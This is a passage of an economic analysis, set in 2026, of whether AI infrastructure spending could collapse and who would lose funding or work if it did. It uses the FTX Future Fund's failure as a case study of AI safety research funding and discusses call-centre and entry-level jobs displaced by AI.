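Spending is unlikely to stay at $730 billion, however. Fitzgerald expects it to reach about $1 trillion in 2027. Francis cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the build-out will need an AI market of $6 trillion a year by 2031, of which today's uses could supply only $1.2–1.8 trillion.

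Falling prices could do as much damage as slower growth. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million in the third quarter, and OpenAI has also been cutting prices. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, of 40–50%. It estimated that the company would be worth 70–81% less with a margin below 35%.

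Costs may fall as well. Meta told investors that its AI service Muse takes a lot of computing power to run, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. The cloud companies' profits will depend partly on whether costs fall faster than prices.

### Borrowing now and in the 1990s

The four big companies have paid for most of their data centres out of profits, but their free cash flow, the cash that remains after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62.4 billion in the year to September from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in during the last quarter. If spending rises to $1 trillion, the companies will probably have to raise much of the increase from lenders or new shareholders.

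Companies have already begun to borrow more. Morgan Stanley counted about $450 billion of AI-related bonds issued in 2026 by early September, twice the total for all of 2025, according to Lee. That sum includes bonds from many companies besides the big four, so it doesn't measure what share of the big four's spending is borrowed.

Debt still seems to be funding a smaller share of the AI boom than it did of the telecom boom. Firms such as Global Crossing borrowed to lay cable before the traffic existed, and had few other profits to repay lenders with. Alphabet could repay a bond out of advertising even if its AI business lost money for years. In June, the investment manager Brent Fredberg called the amount of debt "relatively modest" in eNCA's *Should we fear an AI bubble bust?* (2026), but he warned of trouble from circular financing.

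An exact comparison is difficult because some of today's obligations don't look like debt. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion. Other investors own the rest, and Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that haven't started yet. Specialist data-centre operators such as CoreWeave are more like the old telecom companies, because they have no income from a search engine or online shop to help cover their obligations.

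### The warnings and the reply

On 25 September the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that circular financing could worsen losses. A month later OpenMarkets, a Washington think tank, published a report arguing that a crash could spread well beyond technology companies. Wilkins (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow* that lenders are repackaging data-centre debt and selling it to pension funds and university endowments, and that OpenMarkets compared this debt to the mortgage debt behind the 2008 financial crisis.

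Investors were nervous by then too. In the last week of October, Alphabet lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value, the largest fall in its history (Tangermann, 2026, *Investors Are Getting Palpably Nervous About the AI Industry's Financial Situation*). It had just reported strong growth in its cloud business (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Investors were probably more worried about the cost of that growth than about a lack of customers.

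Optimists reply that the companies are building because they can't keep up with demand. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Anthropic pays significantly more for computing power at short notice than under its long contracts. This higher price is good evidence that the data centres are full, because in a glut their owners would offer spare capacity cheaply.

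But a data centre can be full without customers paying for it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing and infrastructure for research as on the computing it needed to serve customers. It can keep renting that capacity as long as investors believe the research will pay off. They still did in November, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest first sale of shares to the public on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

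### Telling a correction from a collapse

Chip sales can fall sharply while AI use is still growing. Suppose a cloud company has 100 racks of servers and needs 150 next year, so it buys 50. The year after, it needs 170, so it buys only 20. Use has risen by 13%, but orders have dropped by 60%. A bad quarter at Nvidia might therefore mean only that growth in AI use had slowed.

Other signs would help to tell a correction, in which companies cut back and carry on, from a collapse, in which the money stops.

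| Sign | In a correction | In a collapse | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' revenue | Grows more slowly | Falls for several quarters | Up by almost half in one quarter |
| Price of short-term computing power | Drops towards the price of long contracts | Drops far below it | Well above it |
| Building plans | Companies delay some projects | Companies abandon half-built sites and try to escape contracts | Big companies plan to spend more in 2027 |
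| Borrowing | Lenders charge weaker companies more | Even sound companies struggle to borrow, and operators default | Bond sales at twice the 2025 total |
| New shares | Sell at lower prices | Find no buyers | Anthropic's record sale |

Share prices alone are a poor guide to whether AI sales can pay for the spending. Oracle's fell by 19% in five days in June, its worst week since the dot-com crash, yet the big four still spent a record amount in the following quarter. Revenue can also mislead if suppliers are funding their own customers. Payments from customers outside the AI industry, such as banks, hospitals and law firms, are harder to inflate this way. If those payments began to fall, Amazon's investments and Nvidia's guarantees could not make up for the loss for long.

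## Who would lose funding and work if AI spending fell now

Companies and investors could cut AI spending much faster than governments could replace it. Construction workers and startup staff would probably be affected within months, while many doctoral students would notice only when they looked for jobs. Other people are already losing work because AI is succeeding, and a crash might not help them.

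### From the building site to the doctorate

The four largest spenders will put roughly $255 billion into data centres this year, not counting the machines inside them, if they all divide their capital spending as Alphabet does. If they built half as much, wages made up a fifth of the cost and each job cost $100,000 a year, about 255,000 jobs would disappear worldwide. The wage figures are guesses, but they give an idea of the scale. Builders work from one project to the next, so many would lose work because the next site never opened. Electricians might move to houses or power lines, unless a wider recession had stopped that work too.

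Company laboratories are at risk because investors pay for much of their research. Anthropic, for example, spends far more on computing for research than on computing to serve customers. A company that had to fund itself from sales could cut research without immediately losing customers. OpenAI, which spends about twice what it earns, would have to make cuts sooner than Google, which has advertising profits. Even researchers who kept their jobs might lose the computing power for their experiments. Cuts at a few companies would affect most work on the largest models, since few universities can afford to build them.

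Startup staff who take part of their pay in shares could lose their jobs and savings at the same time. Suppose investors put $200 million into a startup valued at $1 billion, on condition that they get their money back first in any sale. The staff own 10%, worth $100 million on paper. If a rival buys the company for $150 million, the investors take all of it and the staff get nothing.

Companies support university research with gifts, fellowships and free computing. Mathematicians seem to rely on this support less than one might expect. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports that, of 181 early-career mathematicians who said how they paid for AI subscriptions, 12% had free access from an AI company and 62% paid with their own money. A group that trains large models needs far more computing and probably depends more on companies.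 A crash could help such a group if it had a steady grant, because data centres with few customers would rent out their machines cheaply.

The main danger for doctoral students is a weak job market when they graduate. About seven in ten new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to work for companies in 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If companies stopped hiring, many new graduates would compete for university posts instead. A student who starts this year might not finish until 2031, so even a crash in 2029 could hurt their job prospects, as the collapse around 1970 hurt those of physicists.

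### Would public money fill the gap?

Governments couldn't come close to replacing the money companies now spend on AI. But university research costs far less than building data centres, so governments could keep much of it going if they chose to.

The National Science Foundation and the Department of Health and Human Services, the two main sources of American government grants for AI, have also had funding problems. For 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut the Foundation's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress settled on $8.75 billion, but until it did, laboratories deciding whether to take on students had to plan for either outcome. In health research, cancelled grants and smaller budgets have disproportionately hurt junior scientists, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Budget Cuts Are Robbing Early-Career Scientists of Their Future*.

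In July 2025 the European Commission, by contrast, proposed a research programme of €175 billion for 2028 to 2034, up from about €95 billion for the current seven years. The new programme would provide €25 billion a year across all subjects, not only AI. Most European research money comes from national governments.

A crash could raise or lower public research funding. Tax revenue falls along with profits and share prices, and research is then an easy budget to cut. In the recession of 2009, however, Congress gave the National Science Foundation an extra $3 billion and the National Institutes of Health about $10 billion to stimulate the economy. That money was temporary, so it could support a laboratory through a bad year or two but couldn't pay for a permanent post.

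### AI safety and the FTX Future Fund

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Some work for the large AI companies, but independent groups rely heavily on a few rich donors. FAR.AI, a research laboratory, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund typically gives only $30–40 million a year, so it couldn't replace a much larger donor.

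In 2022 funding from one such donor disappeared within days. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had provided most of the money for the FTX Future Fund, which opened that February. The fund supported work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and pandemic prevention, and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). By 1 September the fund put its awards at $160 million, Fortune (2022) reported.

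FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund's staff announced their resignation. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their letter that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The total awarded doesn't show how much grantees lost, because some already had their money.

Korbinian Kettnaker had begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, counting on a $158,000 grant, but had received none of the money. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source of funding, and he left on 1 February. Reuters also found at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each.

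Grantees who did have their money were afraid to spend it. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order people to return payments a company made in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. In February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received money from its bankrupt companies to give it back, and threatened legal action. One student in the United States was already trying to return more than $150,000.

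#### Who stepped in

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the main funder to step in. It had funded some of the same organisations for years, mostly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It invited applications from grantees who hadn't received their money or wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It warned that it would judge the applications by a higher standard than in the past, and that a sizeable fraction might not meet it.

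Open Philanthropy later recorded $753,162 in grants to help individuals change careers, not counting its grants to organisations, which it listed separately. Others offered help on a smaller scale. Posts linked from *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* announced emergency funding from a group called Nonlinear two days after the bankruptcy and a job-matching service for grantees the following week.

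Open Philanthropy also lost about half of its available assets during 2022, largely because Moskovitz still owned so many shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company (Berger, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). Two of the field's large funders therefore shrank in the same year, for unrelated reasons.

The collapse also led Open Philanthropy to more than halve its forecast of all future giving to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics and dangerous AI. It had expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to this work. By default, its staff assume that if a field's funding halves, the next dollar does twice as much good, because better projects now go unfunded. On that reasoning, a surviving donor should give more to a field after a collapse. But it takes time to find projects and hire people to assess them. Berger wrote in March 2024 that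 grants to reduce catastrophic risks still hadn't increased much.

#### Charity that depends on share prices

The next large source of money for AI safety, Anthropic stock, may be even more exposed to an AI crash. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a public benefit fund. Some of the money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring.

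If Anthropic's shares fell by 80%, the founders' pledges would still be worth about $22 billion, or 140 times what the Future Fund had awarded. Safety research as a field could comfortably survive such a fall, but a group that had hired people in expectation of a gift might not, especially if the crash came before spring. Companies could also cut their safety teams at the same time, and more people would then compete for the remaining grants.

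Existing donors also have ties to the AI industry. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, as did Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who co-founded Schmidt Sciences. The more of those shares they have kept, the more a crash would reduce what they can give. Manifund reports that in October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced it would by default give a malaria charity any shares it gets by investing in AI companies. The rule is meant to keep its funding of AI policy independent of those companies' fortunes, but it can't protect the grants from a fall in its donors' wealth.

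### People who lose work because AI succeeds

Some people lose their jobs because their company earned too little from AI and failed, and others because their employer found that AI could do their work. These losses may look the same in unemployment figures, but they call for different responses. An engineer at a failed AI startup could wait for investors to return, whereas a translator replaced by AI would probably need a different occupation.

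#### Mathematicians

Young mathematicians worry that AI has become too good at their work. Brandenberger and colleagues at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026, and 69.9% thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Only 9% thought it had risen, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. In the same survey, 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job, the usual route to a permanent post, and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

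One respondent feared that a university would have to choose between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a $40,000-a-year grant for a postdoc. Another found it equally plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with what AI produced.

The survey can't support Romero's conclusion that the field is dying. It spread through department mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and it measured expectations rather than departures. Brandenberger and colleagues call it "an informal temperature check". But almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems, and people in the field may have become more pessimistic since.

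#### Call centres

Worldwide call-centre employment has already fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in no other quarter since 2009.

The decline in call-centre jobs began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, these jobs grew along with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while other office work kept growing. This difference is fairly good evidence that AI is responsible, because a general slowdown should have affected both kinds of work.

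Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of former call-centre workers in those countries who changed jobs moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The Philippines looks like an exception. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), though entry-level openings are a weak point. The industry includes accounting, software and other office services, so it can grow even while call centres elsewhere shrink. AI may also be helping Filipino workers compete. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that labour is easier to trade across borders when language is less of an obstacle. American call centres could therefore lose jobs both to AI and to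 Filipino workers who use it.

#### Newcomers

A company that needs fewer people can stop hiring before it dismisses anyone, so beginners may struggle to find work even if layoffs are rare. In August 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs reported that job growth had slowed since late 2022 in the industries most exposed to AI automation. Lee writes that the slowdown was clearest in call centres and entry-level jobs, and strongest in countries such as Germany, Australia and the United States.

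The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a similar pattern in American payroll records in 2025. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. They allowed for changes at each company, so a few struggling employers can't explain the gap. Other causes are harder to rule out, because when ChatGPT came out, interest rates were also rising and technology companies were shedding staff they had hired during the pandemic.

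Students seem to have noticed the risk to computing jobs. In autumn 2025, 62% of the departments that answered a Computing Research Association survey had fewer computing undergraduates than a year earlier. Students may be right to leave, but enrolment also fell after the dot-com crash of 2000, and people who entered the industry soon after that crash did relatively well, at least in France.

### Why a crash could ease one loss and cause the other

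A crash could slow automation or speed it up, depending partly on what it did to the price of AI. Suppose a company pays $3 for a person to answer a customer's question and $2 for an AI system to do it. The company would keep its staff if investors stopped covering AI developers' losses and the price rose to $4. If bankrupt data centre operators rented out their machines cheaply and the price fell to $1, it would replace them sooner. A lasting price rise seems less likely, since Anthropic is already close to covering its costs and anyone could still download open-weight models.

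A crash would do more to delay abilities that AI doesn't yet have. A customer service worker who handles complaints too complicated for today's systems might keep the job for several more years. Mathematicians might also face less competition from AI if OpenAI could no longer afford to set 10,000 AI agents to work on one problem. But their universities would probably have smaller endowments and less funding from companies, so a student who no longer worried about competing with AI could still fail to find an academic job.

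Employers in a recession also have more reason to look for savings. A company that had put off replacing its call centre with AI to avoid disruption might go ahead once its sales fell. A crash could therefore put customer service agents out of work as well as AI engineers, because the technology could be good enough to replace the agents even after investors had lost faith in it.

Most of the people affected might have nothing to do with AI. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, former second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a stock market crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would cost American households more than $20 trillion. The resulting drop in their spending would cut economic growth by about two percentage points, before counting the fall in investment. By a common rule of thumb, that would raise the unemployment rate by about one percentage point, or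 roughly 1.7 million Americans. Many of the jobs at risk would be in shops, restaurants and hotels, whose customers include people with shares in AI companies. Central banks and governments could limit the damage, and share prices have moved a great deal since she made the estimate.
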